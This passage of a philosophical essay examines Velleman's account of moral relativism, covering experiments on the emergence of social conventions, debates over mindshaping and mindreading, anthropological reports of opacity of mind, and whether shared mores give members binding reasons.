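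At *p* = 0.3, for example, A-users get an average of 0.9 and B-users get 1.4. Each A-user therefore does better by switching to B, even though everyone would get 3 if they all used A and only 2 if they all used B. Where everyone uses B, the first person to try A gets 0 instead of 2, and so does each person they greet. The 0 represents a misunderstanding. For example, people who bow might take an outstretched hand as a request for money.

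Innovators do better if they can find one another. Suppose 30 people in a community of 100 use A and arrange their lives so that 60% of their encounters are with other A-users. The average payoff from A is now 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If everyone has the same number of encounters, about 83% of the B-users' encounters are with other B-users, and the average payoff from B is about 1.66. A can therefore survive among people who mostly see each other, even though it would die out if they mixed freely. Velleman's bottle-cap collectors are in this position.

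The game does not guarantee that a group will settle on the best available convention or that the convention will be fair. It also suggests that people care more about being understood than about how they are understood only if the two greetings differ modestly in value. If A were worth 18 instead of 3, it would be a better choice than B once more than 10% of people used it.

### Experiments with names

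Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli tested whether conventions can arise in this way in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015). They recruited people online and put them into groups, most with 24 members. In each round, the computer paired people up and showed both partners the same photograph of a face, and each typed any name they liked for it. If the names matched, both earned 50 cents, and if not, both lost 25 cents. Each then saw the partner's answer and went on to another partner. The participants didn't know how large their group was, and they earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

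When anyone in a group could meet anyone else, the group settled on a single name. This also happened in larger groups of 48 and 96. When each person could meet only the same four neighbours, different parts of the group settled on different names. Both results support Velleman. People who were only trying to match their current partner produced a convention for the whole group, and how far it spread depended on who met whom.

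In a later experiment, *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Baronchelli studied how an established name could change. They let ten online groups each agree on a name, then added confederates working for the researchers who always used the same alternative. The other members abandoned the established name when confederates made up about a quarter of the group or more, but not when the minority was smaller.

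The two names were equally good, so by the reasoning of the greeting game the new one should work better only once more than half the group uses it. A quarter can be enough because people don't know the share for the whole group. They go by the partners they have met recently, and a few will have met the minority unusually often.

Suppose each person remembers which name each of their last three partners used and copies the majority. If 30% of people use the new name, about 22% of the group will have encountered it at least twice in three meetings. If its original users also follow the majority, the new name falls to about 22% in the next round and then to about 12%. But if they refuse to switch, its share rises to about 45% (their 30% plus 22% of everyone else), then to about 60% and 75% in the following two rounds.

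The confederates, however, risked nothing by holding out. An ordinary person who insisted on an unfamiliar greeting would get blank looks for weeks, and most people would give up before enough others joined them. The experiment shows what a determined minority can do, but not how often one forms. Changing the name of a face in a photograph is also much easier than changing what one finds offensive.

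### What counts as the same greeting

The greeting game depends on everybody agreeing about which movements match. Velleman describes a case, from the anthropologist Edwin Ardener, in which they might not. An English "hand" ends at the wrist, but *aka*, the word that Ibo speakers in south-eastern Nigeria use in their term for shaking hands, refers to everything from just below the shoulder. English speakers therefore see a handshake and a grip on the arm as two different greetings, while Ibo speakers see them as cooler and warmer versions of the same one. If one person offers a hand and the other grips their forearm, only the Ibo speaker will think that they have matched. Nobody could fill in the game's table without choosing between these two ways of classifying greetings.

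Any attempt to explain doables with Lewis's model alone has a serious gap. Lewis begins with people who already have a set of options and need to choose the same one, while Velleman wants to explain how they come to have those options. Lepore and Stone report a related objection from the philosopher Andrei Marmor, that drivers would have needed to avoid each other even without a rule of the road, but nobody needed to coordinate on how to play chess before the game existed. Chess players have to converge on the game itself as well as on how to play it. Lepore and Stone think people can do this only if they already have relationships and institutions through which to work out unclear rules and argue about them.

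One possible reply is that coordination can begin before anyone has a concept of what they are doing. Honeybees tell each other where to find nectar by dancing, and Lepore and Stone note that the bees need not form any expectations about one another for this to work. Something similar might happen with people. Suppose a small child strains to reach a cup and a parent hands it over. After this has happened many times, the child only has to hold out an arm to be given the cup. Eventually the child can set out to ask for things by holding out an arm. The parent already knows what asking is, but two creatures who didn't could in principle come to ask for things in the same way.

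Velleman similarly suggests that human beings first developed shared schemes for interpreting one another's behaviour, and then became agents by trying to fit those schemes. This closes some of the gap, but it fits awkwardly with the order of his argument, whose first two steps describe agents who seek common ground with others because they aim to make sense. If the common ground came before agents, the aim that produced it can't yet have been the aim of action. Velleman would have to say that people had a drive to interpret and be interpreted before this drive made them agents, which is plausible if the drive began as part of their sociality.

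Some evidence also suggests that groups can create categories as well as choose between them. In *Experimental Evidence for Scale-Induced Category Convergence across Populations* (2021), Douglas Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola had people invent labels for unfamiliar shapes that varied gradually. To understand each other's labels, partners had to agree on where to draw the boundaries between kinds. People working alone or in small groups ended up with very different categories, while separate groups of 50 ended up with similar ones.

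The participants already knew how to label things and take turns, and the researchers had told them what the task was. Shapes are also simpler than actions. An arrest involves laws, police and courts, and no one could establish the practice just by repeating a gesture until others caught on. A community could perhaps build it from simpler doables it already had, such as accusing someone, giving orders and taking a captive. Explaining how a particular community did so would require legal history, since the greeting game applies only once there is a way of making arrests that officers and suspects both recognise.

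## Evidence that people make themselves readable

Velleman calls his account of how groups converge speculative sociology because it makes claims about human behaviour that he does not test. If he is right, people should find it easier to interpret those who are like them. They should also adjust their behaviour so that others can interpret it, partly because they want to be understood. This motive is the hardest to establish, because much of what helps others understand you also helps them predict you.

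Behavior can be predictable without being understandable, or the reverse. If a clerk rejects every form that reaches her after three o'clock, visitors soon learn to come earlier, but they may have no idea why she does it. A close friend's jokes may surprise you every time and still be just the sort of thing she would say. Velleman thinks people want others to make sense of them as persons, so being predictable like the clerk would not satisfy them.

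### Shared norms of thinking

Philosophers use the term "folk psychology" for the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe, want and feel. On what the philosopher Victoria McGeer calls the standard view, people do this rather like scientists, guessing at hidden mental causes to explain and predict behaviour. *Mind-making practices* (McGeer 2015) proposes a "regulative view" instead, on which people learn to bring their own minds into line with shared norms about what to believe on given evidence, what to want, and what to do in light of both. They can read one another largely because they have all learned to think in similar ways.

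McGeer compares this to learning chess. As you improve, you shape your thinking to the rules and strategies of the game, and you begin to see what your opponent is up to without having to work it out. If she makes a nonsensical move, you assume one of you has made a mistake and sort out which, rather than wondering what unusual rules she might be following. McGeer thinks people treat each other in much the same way outside chess. If a colleague says a meeting is on Tuesday and a minute later says it is on Wednesday, then besides revising your theory of what he believes, you ask him which he means and expect him to stick to his answer.

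A squirrel that runs up a tree to escape a dog is also easy to understand, though it never learned any norms. McGeer replies that any animal has to behave fairly rationally to survive, but humans can also state the norms of rationality, argue about them and hold themselves to them. She thinks this is why we understand each other much better than we understand squirrels, even though human behaviour is more complicated.

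If McGeer is right, people who have learned different norms should understand each other less well. She mentions the bows and hand gestures that puzzle foreigners, and the difficulty autistic and non-autistic people have understanding each other. Researchers have mostly studied the trouble autistic people have understanding others, but McGeer points out that non-autistic people have just as much trouble understanding autistic people. This would be surprising if non-autistic people were simply better at detecting mental states.

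Ian Apperly (2026), in the symposium *Mindshaping*, reports results from 2,500 adolescents and adults who took a new test of mindreading, the ability to work out what others think and feel. As he had predicted, people found it easier to read others who were similar to them. The best mindreaders overall could adapt to how similar or different the other person was.

These findings support the claim that similarity helps, but they don't favour McGeer over every version of the standard view. According to simulation theory, you work out what other people think by imagining yourself in their place, using your own mind as the model. That method would also work best on people like you, and it would fail in both directions between autistic and non-autistic people. The findings also don't show why people are alike. Neighbours may resemble each other because they went to the same schools and watch the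 same television, even if none of them tried to be readable.

### The holism problem

In *What Is Mindshaping?*, Tadeusz Zawidzki (2026) gives a reason why people would have to become alike. The argument starts from the fact that behaviour depends on whole networks of beliefs and desires. A noise in the kitchen may frighten one person but not another who knows the cat is in there. Any finite stretch of behaviour is compatible with infinitely many sets of thoughts, so it is unclear how people work out what others are thinking. Zawidzki calls this the holism problem. The ten attitudes that gave an observer 1,024 possible readings were a small example of it.

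His solution is mindshaping, which makes minds more alike, and so easier to interpret, through close imitation, teaching, norms and the stories people tell about themselves. Interpreters can ignore most possibilities because most people they meet have learned to find the same facts relevant and to prefer the same outcomes. Mindshaping begins at birth and continues throughout life, as adults regulate themselves to fit roles that their community can easily interpret.

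That last claim is very close to what Velleman calls generosity. It also reverses a familiar story about evolution, because Zawidzki thinks people mostly help others to read their minds. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mindshaping* describes the familiar story, some of our ancestors gained an advantage by hiding their mental states from competitors, others then evolved ways of uncovering them, and the contest continued until people could attribute beliefs and desires.

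The philosopher Pierre Jacob doubts that the holism problem is as serious as Zawidzki believes. Jacob's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, in Cognition and Culture, discusses a well-known test for children. A puppet called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Another puppet, Anne, moves it to a box, and the children have to say where Sally will look for it. The expected answer is the basket, but Zawidzki points out that someone might have told Sally about the move. He thinks a child who had really mastered the concept of belief would hesitate and perhaps look for more evidence.

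Jacob replies that a person can be entitled to a belief without ruling out every alternative. You can trust your eyes, for example, without first proving that they are reliable. If the same is true of beliefs about other minds, interpreting people need not be intractable, and it may be possible without mindshaping.

Jacob is right that nobody has to eliminate infinitely many possibilities. But you are entitled to trust your eyesight only because it is usually accurate. Quick judgments about other minds would also have to be usually accurate, and this may well depend on people being fairly alike, so mindshaping could still matter for accuracy. Velleman can accept Jacob's conclusion in any case, since he needs only the claim that similarity makes interpretation quicker and easier.

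### The bootstrapping problem

Zawidzki regards a different objection, the bootstrapping problem, as the main challenge to his view. To shape yourself to other people's expectations, you seem to need to know what they expect, which takes mindreading because expectations are states of mind. But if mindreading depends on mindshaping, it is hard to see how mindshaping could have started. Velleman's account faces the same problem, because you can't fit others' assumptions about you without some idea of what they are.

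Some kinds of shaping don't require mindreading. Baby rats learn which foods to prefer from smells on their mother's mouth, and small children copy what adults do, including steps that serve no purpose. An adult can use praise and scolding to teach a child to meet expectations the child cannot yet describe. But it is unclear how much shaping can achieve without mindreading. At the same symposium as Apperly, the psychologist Ildikó Király asked whether imitation and teaching could support subtle forms of cooperation without at least a simple kind of mindreading. As the philosopher Alessandra Tanesini notes, people who offer mindshaping as an alternative to mindreading have to show that mindshaping came first.

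Peters (2018) argues in *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading* that neither process comes first. Stereotypes can also narrow the possible interpretations of a person, and some are accurate because observers have noticed real patterns, not because people conform to them. Mindshaping works better when the person doing it believes what they say about someone's mind, and belief normally requires some evidence. A boy whose mother is convinced that he is already a gifted pianist will feel more pressure to become one than a boy whose mother merely wishes he were.

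Peters supports this with a 1975 experiment by Richard Miller and colleagues on littering. The researchers repeatedly told some children that they should be tidy and others that they were tidy. The children told they were tidy littered much less, and the change lasted. Those told they should be tidy improved only moderately and then went back to littering as much as a control group.

Velleman has cited the same experiment, which fits his view that people try to act in line with how they understand themselves. It is weaker evidence that people want others to understand them, because a child who has come to think of herself as tidy may pick up her litter even when nobody else is around.

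### Turning a table in a doorway

The philosopher Adam Morton questions whether people need to understand one another before they can cooperate. Suppose you and a helper have to turn a table to carry it through a narrow doorway. It hardly matters whether you turn it left or right, as long as you both turn it the same way. Your helper moves as if to turn right, and you settle the direction by shifting your hands to match. You now expect him to turn right, partly because that is what he should do.

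A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book this example comes from considers the objection that you must have inferred your helper's intention from his movements. Morton doesn't deny this, but argues that if you had moved as if to turn left, your helper would probably not have turned right. You were helping to decide what he would do as well as finding out. Morton concludes that we sometimes understand each other because we can cooperate, though philosophers have usually supposed the reverse.

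Morton calls this way of deciding solution thinking. *Folk Psychology is not a Predictive Device* (Morton 1996) sets out a version of it in steps. You first look for outcomes that would count as standard solutions, given what you know of everyone's beliefs and desires. You then consider which of your own actions could lead to one of these outcomes, and reject any for which you can't expect the others to do their part. Finally, you perform one of the remaining actions.

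In one of his examples, Yolanthe has arranged to meet Bruno at the train station, but a strike disrupts the trains and she arrives by bus. She remembers that he likes high places, and that he knows she likes optical curiosities, so she goes to the camera obscura overlooking the gorge. She won't be surprised if he isn't there. She uses what she knows about Bruno's mind to decide where to go, without first having to predict where he will go.

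Morton also describes how people might benefit from classifying one another even if their predictions were false. In his example, the members of a community keep meeting in situations where each gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats. They judge from a person's general manner whether he is in state A or state B. They cooperate with anyone who seems to be in A and cheat anyone who seems to be in B.

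Members of this community may believe that people in state A usually cooperate. That could be false, since what a person does depends on how she classifies the other person, not on her own state. But whenever two people each take the other to be in A, both do reasonably well. Morton remarks that children in such a society would learn early to produce the signs of A, such as a firm handshake and an authentic accent.

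These people have a strong motive to be readable but none to be understood. A man with the right handshake would benefit from it just as much if state A did not exist. Morton therefore has a rival explanation of the convergence Velleman describes. People may settle on recognisable ways of acting because they need to move tables and deal with strangers, and come to understand each other partly as a by-product. Morton even says that folk psychology exists because ethics exists, although he calls a situation ethical whenever it matters to each person what the others do. The two explanations differ most clearly over cases where people have no practical need to understand each other, since Velleman would expect them to want to anyway.

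### Breaching exercises

Harold Garfinkel, who founded the school of sociology to which Harvey Sacks belonged, had his students find out what happens when someone stops making sense. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), he describes asking them to spend fifteen minutes to an hour at home acting as though they were lodgers. They had to be polite, avoid getting personal and speak only when spoken to.

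Of 49 students, five refused to do the exercise and four tried without success. The other students' families were stupefied and worked hard to find an explanation, suggesting that the student was ill, had been working too hard or had quarrelled with a fiancée. In another of these "breaching" exercises, students asked people to clarify ordinary remarks. When an acquaintance asked one student how he was, the student asked whether he meant health, finances or school work. The acquaintance went red in the face and said he had only been trying to be polite.

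The lodgers are especially useful for separating prediction from understanding. After ten minutes of watching someone ask permission to open the refrigerator, you can predict fairly well that he will ask before taking a second snack. But the families also seem to have wanted to understand him, because they asked why he was doing it and suggested explanations involving his state of mind and recent troubles.

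The evidence has serious limits, however. Garfinkel said that the exercises were demonstrations, not strictly experiments. He had no comparison group, and the students wrote the reports themselves. Some relatives complained that the student was being inconsiderate or impolite, so they may have been reacting to coldness as much as to behavior they couldn't understand. The exercises are also better evidence about the people watching than about the person behaving strangely. Some of the students who refused said they were afraid to try, which could equally mean that they dreaded becoming unintelligible to their families or that they dreaded an argument.

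### Steady partners

Psychologists have tested more rigorously whether people make themselves predictable. In 2011, Cordula Vesper and colleagues asked pairs of people to press keys either at the same moment or one immediately after the other. Their timing varied less than when they did the task alone, and the steadier it was, the better they coordinated. This relationship disappeared when two people did independent tasks next to each other.

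Sabu, Curioni and colleagues (2020) explain in *How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?* that researchers later found the same strategy in other tasks. When two people grasp something together and one leads, the leader tends to move less variably, which makes it easier for the other to follow. People producing a force together also vary it less than they do alone.

Sabu and colleagues then studied how people cope with an erratic partner. A participant sat opposite a lab assistant, with a screen between them and an elastic band connecting their hands. Each second, a new target lit up on each side, and the two had to hit their own targets accurately and at the same time. The band pulled harder when the targets were farther apart. The average distance between targets was about 50 centimetres for everyone, but the distance varied more in one group (standard deviation 9.55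 centimetres) than in the other (2.22 centimetres).

In the first experiment, with 36 participants after exclusions, the pulls came in an unpredictable order, and people with the more variable partner were less accurate. When the order was predictable, in the second experiment, variability no longer reduced accuracy, and people with the variable partner even learned to handle a wider range of pulls. A partner's variability seems to cause no trouble if people know what to expect.

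Similarity helps with movement too. *Dynamic similarity promotes interpersonal coordination in joint-action* (2015) presents evidence that each person has a characteristic way of moving that stays the same over time, and that people who move alike coordinate better. But reading the other person may matter less than one would think. Putra and Kano (2026), in *Successful coordination emerges from aligned self-predictions in a dynamic motor interaction*, observed 70 people, in 64 pairs, taking turns to hit a ball. A pair's success was most strongly associated with how well the players anticipated the outcomes of their own actions.

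Vesper's participants had to coordinate, and without being told to, they made themselves easier to predict by steadying their timing, much as Velleman says people make themselves predictable in conversation. However, a partner can use steady timing to predict when you will press a key, but not to learn why. People also became steadier in order to complete a task together, as Morton would expect. *Response Coordination Emerges in Cooperative but Not Competitive Joint Task* likewise reports that partners coordinated their responses when cooperating but not when competing. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that people make themselves predictable when it is useful, but hardly any evidence of a standing need to be understood.

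### The sense of should

In *The Sense of Should* (2021), Jordan Theriault, Liane Young and Lisa Feldman Barrett use predictability to explain why people often feel they should do what others expect, even when they will get no reward for it and no punishment for refusing. They begin with the idea that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next, and that wrong predictions take extra energy because the brain has to deal with information it did not anticipate.

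Other people are a major source of surprises. If you do what they expect, they tend to react in ways you expect, which makes your surroundings easier to predict. Theriault and colleagues suggest that people therefore come to find violating others' expectations unpleasant, and that they experience this discomfort as social pressure.

If this is right, wanting a quiet life would be enough to make you feel bound by your neighbours' customs, even if you had no wish for them to understand you. The proposal is theoretical, but it shows that a much simpler motive than Velleman's could produce a good deal of conformity.

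The proposal has a problem with the word "expect", which can mean either predict or demand. Suppose a man is always late. His friends predict that he will be late tonight, and he would surprise them by being on time. But he feels no obligation to be late. He feels he should arrive on time, as his friends demand. Theriault and colleagues could reply that he also has to deal with his friends' complaints, but after ten years he can predict those well too. McGeer can explain the case more easily, since on her view people hold each other to norms as well as predicting what they will do.

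### Where people say that minds are opaque

Some of the hardest cases for Velleman come from societies where people avoid discussing what others think or feel. Anthropologists call this opacity of mind and have described it in many parts of the Pacific. Velleman discusses several examples in a chapter he added to the second edition of *Foundations for Moral Relativism*.

The Baining of Papua New Guinea are reluctant to speculate about motives and feelings, including their own. If you ask them why a man did something, the most common answer is "I don't know about him." Rosaldo found that the Ilongot did not usually consider whether offenders knew they were doing wrong when deciding whom to blame. The Sherpas of Nepal are similar, and one might answer a question about someone's motives with "How should I know, we can't see into other people's heads?"

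Among the Sherpas, this reticence helps keep the peace. People who quarrel still have to live near each other, so those settling a dispute try to get both sides to agree on a version of events that saves face, whether or not it is accurate. They may flog both the accuser and the accused to make them agree. Sherpas also rely on shame more than guilt. Shame mainly concerns public standing, which a settlement can restore, whereas guilt might set a person apart permanently.

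These customs are a problem because Velleman originally explained intelligibility in psychological terms, and by that definition the Baining appear to have little interest in whether anyone makes sense.

Velleman replies that a community's shared scheme for interpreting behaviour doesn't have to be psychological. It can explain behaviour by people's roles and the scenarios they are taking part in, as the Kaluli do with the man who stamps around the yard. Velleman thinks all agents are committed to making their behaviour their own doing, but that communities have different conceptions of what this involves. Kant's conception involves judging whether a desire is a good enough reason to act, and it would be odd if Sherpas could act only by thinking of themselves in terms their upbringing discourages.

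This is a reasonable reply. The stamping man's neighbours can predict that he will go on stamping, and they also know what set him off and that compensation would probably satisfy him, which is a kind of understanding. But the reply also makes Velleman's account less demanding. If you can make sense to others just by playing a recognisable part, you have no general need for them to know your motives.

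People in some societies routinely keep ordinary facts to themselves. Velleman cites a report that a Malagasy speaker who knows exactly where somebody is may say that the person is "in the market or at home". The anthropologist Clifford Geertz found that vague or mildly false answers to casual questions were normal in Java and needed no reason. Someone who grew up there will recognise this sort of answer and know not to rely on it, so the speaker can conceal what he knows while still doing something everyone can interpret.

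### Blame without motives

People who avoid talking about minds may still be able to read them. The anthropologist Edward Schieffelin reports that the Kaluli avoid attributing feelings or intentions that someone has not already made public, even if they have a pretty good idea what these are. *The Minds of God(s) and Humans* describes strong prohibitions among the iTaukei, the indigenous people of Fiji, on inferring mental states, which would have little point if nobody could infer them.

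In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Rita McNamara and colleagues compared iTaukei on Yasawa Island with Fijians of Indian descent and with Canadians and Americans. Participants judged stories about intentional harms, accidental harms and failed attempts to cause harm. The iTaukei gave more weight to outcomes and judged accidents more harshly than the other groups did. But drawing attention to the characters' thoughts beforehand affected the iTaukei more than the other groups. The iTaukei could evidently take thoughts into account, though perhaps they did not usually do so.

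In a larger study, Clark Barrett and colleagues told people in ten societies stories about theft, battery, poisoning a well and other violations. People in all ten took intentions or mitigating circumstances into account, but how much they did so varied greatly.

Opinions can also differ within a single community. *Causal inferences about others' behavior among the Wampar, Papua New Guinea* describes how people there responded to a story about a couple who did not know the truth about their situation. Everybody thought what happened was bad, but half blamed the couple and half said the couple were not responsible because they hadn't known. Many were more interested in what to do next than in why it had happened, and some refused to offer any explanation.

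None of this shows that people who ignore intentions when they assign blame also ignore them in conversation. You can know that your neighbour broke your window by accident and still think he should pay for it. Experiments on blame are therefore an indirect test of Velleman's view. A more direct test would be whether people in these societies try to make their own motives clear to others.

Researchers have suggested several reasons why people might prefer to treat minds as opaque, with different implications for Velleman. One hypothesis in *God's mind on morality*, another study of Fiji, is that where norms regulate behaviour closely, knowing what people think does little to help predict what they will do. If so, mindshaping can work so well that people have little need to read minds. A second hypothesis is that on small islands, where it is hard to avoid a neighbour after a quarrel, it may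 be safer to focus on what he did than to argue about what he meant.

The article on the Wampar adds that people may be respecting one another's privacy, or may be afraid of how others would use what they learned. Someone with that fear would still want his neighbours to be able to predict his behaviour, but would prefer them not to know what he was thinking.

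## How a shared custom could give its members binding reasons

An ethnographer can report that people in a town admire the rich, and explain how they came to do so, without giving anyone a reason to join in. So far, Velleman's account of how groups converge likewise explains why communities have mores but not why their members should follow them. If he stopped there, he would have no answer to a nihilist, who thinks that nothing is really wrong anywhere.

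In the introduction to *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman argues that the authority of mores has to come from the mores themselves. It can't come from a universal duty to follow local customs, because he denies that there are universal obligations. Nor can it come from people's fear of punishment or desire to fit in, because morality also binds people who don't care about either.

Velleman assumes that morality binds people by giving them "complete and compelling" reasons. A complete reason is a set of facts that favours an action without any further assumptions. He imagines that needing shelter gives the Mbuti a reason to build a lean-to and the Kikuyu a reason to build a hut. A relativist has to say that the same fact, needing shelter, favours a lean-to in one community and a hut in the other. If an Mbuti's complete reason were instead that he needs shelter and is an Mbuti, a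 Kikuyu could agree that this is a reason for a lean-to. The two peoples would then agree about reasons and differ only in their circumstances.

### Directions to Washington Square

In the central chapter of *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman imagines walking down Fifth Avenue at noon on New Year's Day 2020 and asking a stranger the way to Washington Square. The answer "It's straight ahead" tells him what he needs to know, even if he is so confused that he thinks he is the novelist Edith Wharton and the year is 1920. The fact behind the answer is that the square is straight ahead of David Velleman at that moment, but if the stranger had put it that way, it would not have helped him in his confusion.

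He takes this point from the philosopher John Perry, who wrote about words like "I", "here" and "now", which refer to different things depending on who uses them and when. If you replace them with names and dates, you can state the same fact, but you may no longer be able to act on it.

Velleman thinks moral words work in a similar way. A member of a community says that something is wrong, without saying for whom, while an ethnographer says that it is wrong for members of that community. Both state the same fact, but only the member's way of putting it can guide anyone. Velleman also uses this idea to answer the objection that values can't be derived from facts. When residents of Greenwich Village say that scholars are admirable, they are expressing, as members of that community, the fact that scholarship draws admiration there.

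The comparison is incomplete, because directions guide only people who want to go somewhere. Someone out for a stroll can hear "straight ahead" and turn left without making a mistake. If moral guidance worked like that, people could escape it by having other plans. Velleman therefore needs a force as well as a standpoint, and he models the force on gravity.

### Reasons as weights

Velleman suggests that considerations have weight as reasons only where some force guides people toward adopting actions and attitudes. He compares this force to gravity. Rocks have weight only where gravity pulls on them, and "down" is just the direction it pulls. Similarly, what is "to be adopted" is whatever the force guides people toward. He identifies this force as the drive toward mutual interpretability, which in this book arises from the drive toward sociality.

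| Weight | Reasons |
|---|---|
| A rock | A consideration, such as somebody's wealth |
| Gravity | The drive toward mutual interpretability |
| The Earth | Dealings with other members of the community, which shared ways of acting make possible |
| Down | To be adopted |
| Telling someone that a rock is heavy | Telling someone that a person is admirable |
| Feeling the rock's weight in your hand | Considering the reason yourself |

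Customs bind people by the same force in every community, though they call for different actions. If each community instead had its own method of reasoning, that method would be another local custom, and its members would need a reason to follow it.

Clark notes that agents who share a motive may still have different reasons. This would be a problem for anyone trying to prove from the shared motive alone that some reasons hold for everybody, but a relativist can welcome it.

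### A community that admires the rich

Velleman then asks readers to imagine living in a community that admires people for being wealthy. To justify admiring a particular millionaire, members point out that she is the sort of person we admire. A dissenter might say that we all admire the wrong sort of person. Others will ask him what makes the rich uninteresting or unsuitable as role models, and what he would want from a role model instead. His justification will fail unless it eventually appeals to some attitude that people there ordinarily have. He can also say that he just doesn't admire her, but then he is no longer trying to justify himself.

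Velleman says that in this community wealth is a presumptive reason for admiration, which other things the members value can defeat. Wealth is a reason because the members have converged on admiring the rich, which makes it easier for them to tell whom each of them admires and how each regards the rich.

According to Velleman, the reason for members to admire the millionaire is that she is rich, not that everybody else admires her. The shared admiration is only the frame of reference within which her wealth counts as a reason. In the same way, the square is straight ahead from the position of someone heading south on Fifth Avenue, and mentioning that position doesn't make the directions any more complete.

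Without this distinction, Velleman would be appealing to the desire to fit in, which he has ruled out. Suppose Emil finds wealth dull but praises a millionaire because his neighbours do, and would praise beekeepers if they did. Dora thinks about the fortune the millionaire has built and is impressed. Only Dora is responding to the reason. She need not think about her neighbours, just as someone lifting a rock need not think about the Earth.

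But Dora's reason still depends on her neighbours. If they gradually stopped admiring the rich, wealth would no longer be a reason for admiration there, though nothing about the millionaire had changed. We easily accept that a rock weighs less on the Moon, but this kind of dependence is harder to accept for admiration. Dora would probably think either that her neighbours were now missing something or that she had been wrong all along. Unless the change followed from other things they already valued, Velleman would have to say that everyone had been right at the time.

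### Whether guidance needs an "us"

Velleman claims that naming the community turns a norm into a mere report. Kauppinen replies that he has known Finns for whom the explicit statement "A Finn doesn't lie" guides action. Velleman could answer that these people know they are Finns, just as directions for David Velleman would help somebody who knew he was David Velleman. Kauppinen would probably agree, since he thinks guidance requires a thought about oneself, of the form "I ought to do this", whether or not anyone names the community.

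But you can also reach that thought from a norm that covers everybody. If you believe that nobody should lie, you can conclude "I shouldn't lie" without thinking about "us", and that first-person conclusion is enough to guide you. Perry's point explains how a local norm could guide people, but a universal norm could guide them in the same way. This is a problem for Velleman's stronger claim that, because guidance is always relative to a perspective, there can't be reasons independent of every perspective.

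Kauppinen adds that people often seem to endorse norms as holding for everyone. It would be odd to say that torture is wrong but that it isn't wrong for the jihadist group ISIS to torture, because the second half contradicts the first. By contrast, it makes sense to say "It's straight ahead, but not if you're walking north." If "wrong" contained a hidden "for us", the sentence about torture should make just as much sense.

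Velleman could reply that people don't notice the hidden reference, just as they can say that something is at rest without noticing that they mean at rest relative to the Earth. That is possible, but then he can't use how people ordinarily talk as evidence for his view.

### Whether being ordinary justifies anything

The millionaire example relies on a view of justification that Velleman finds in John Stuart Mill: the only reasons to value something are features it shares with other things people value. Kauppinen doubts that people justify themselves in this way. Someone who praises Hannah Arendt's insight into modern statecraft offers that insight as a reason for anyone to admire Arendt, and thinks less of people who remain unmoved. Kauppinen cites the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who claim something is valid go beyond the "provincial standards" of their own community.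 Kauppinen's example of brutal arrests also suggests that showing conduct to be ordinary may not help to defend it, since critics may be objecting to the fact that it is ordinary.

Velleman can accommodate this complaint, as Kauppinen acknowledges, if brutality interferes with something else that people ordinarily want from arrests. All criticism would still have to rest ultimately on attitudes that the community shares. Velleman's evidence for this is that an argument fails to persuade listeners if it appeals to nothing they care about. That is surely true, but an argument can be good even if it doesn't persuade its listeners.

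Velleman also asks why, if some people are simply admirable, members of a community mostly agree about whom to admire while different communities disagree. One possible answer is that people learn from their neighbours, about facts as well as values. Communities have disagreed about what causes fevers, even though the causes are the same everywhere. Velleman would say that the facts determine where beliefs should converge, whereas people have more leeway in what they admire. He may be right, but his critics deny this difference, and the pattern of agreement alone can't settle the dispute.

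Another doubt is whether something deserves a feeling just because the feeling makes sense. D'Arms (2014), in *Velleman on Reacting and Valuing*, imagines that you laugh at a story told by an attractive date, then repeat it to a friend the next day and realise that it wasn't funny. Your laughter was intelligible because you were enjoying the evening and wanted to get on with her. D'Arms concludes that a response can be intelligible even if its object doesn't merit it. If so, admiring the rich might make people easy to understand even if the rich don't deserve admiration.

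Velleman replies that perhaps you "mistook pretty for witty", in which case you misjudged the story and later saw your mistake. If you knew at the time that you were laughing partly out of attraction, you were having a good laugh, much as people have a good cry.

D'Arms thinks Velleman should say that only some of the considerations that make laughter intelligible bear on whether something is funny, but Velleman would then have to explain which ones. The millionaire's wealth should bear on whether she is admirable, but the convenience of getting on with her admirers should not. The distinction between a reason and its frame gives the right result. It is less clear how the drive to be understood could explain that distinction, since admiring someone for her money and admiring her to get on with the neighbours are equally easy to understand.

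### How compelling the reasons are

In *Well functioning daos and moral relativism*, Sarkissian (2022) raises a point he credits to Sandeep Sreekumar. If a reason binds someone because she wants to be interpretable, its strength seems to depend on how much she wants this. This desire might give her some reason to follow a custom, but it is unclear whether it could give her a "complete and compelling" one.

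Velleman has a partial answer. A reason is complete if it needs no further facts to support it, however strong or weak the drive is. And if all reasons get their weight from one drive, weakening it doesn't change which of them outweigh the others. Suppose that Farid's reasons to keep a promise have a weight of 6 and his reasons to break it have a weight of 4, each multiplied by the strength of his drive. He has most reason to keep the promise whether that strength is 1 or 0.1, though a weaker drive might make him act on impulse more often.

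This answer works only if there is a single drive. But as the case of secrecy showed, being intelligible to yourself can conflict with being intelligible to your community, and you might care about one more than the other.

Suppose Farid's reasons to keep the promise get their weight from his wish to be understood by others, and his reasons to break it get theirs from his wish to understand himself. If his wish to be understood by others were half as strong, the weight of his reasons to keep the promise would fall from 6 to 3, and he would have most reason to break it. Morality would then not bind Farid if he cared too little about being understood, although it was supposed to bind even people who don't care about fitting in.

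One could avoid this by saying that the standard of intelligibility belongs to the nature of action, and so applies to Farid however weak his drive is. Hazlett interprets the 2009 book this way, and doubts that this view solves the original puzzle. Velleman hoped to explain normativity, the authority that reasons and standards have over people, in terms of psychology, which he thought was clearer. But if psychology already includes that authority, it is puzzling too. People who are puzzled by how norms could be built into the world may be just as puzzled by the claim that they are built into agency.

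Velleman would say that his account of agency assumes only an aim. Clark quotes his view that having an aim is enough to establish a criterion of success and failure. An archer who misses the target has clearly failed at what she was trying to do, but if she was hardly trying, it is unclear why the miss should matter much to her.

Velleman seems to have two options. He can say that reasons get their authority from a drive people actually have, which makes the authority no more mysterious than the drive but also makes it depend on how strong the drive is. Or he can say that the authority doesn't depend on the drive's strength, but then he still needs to explain where it comes from.

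### Agents and shmagents

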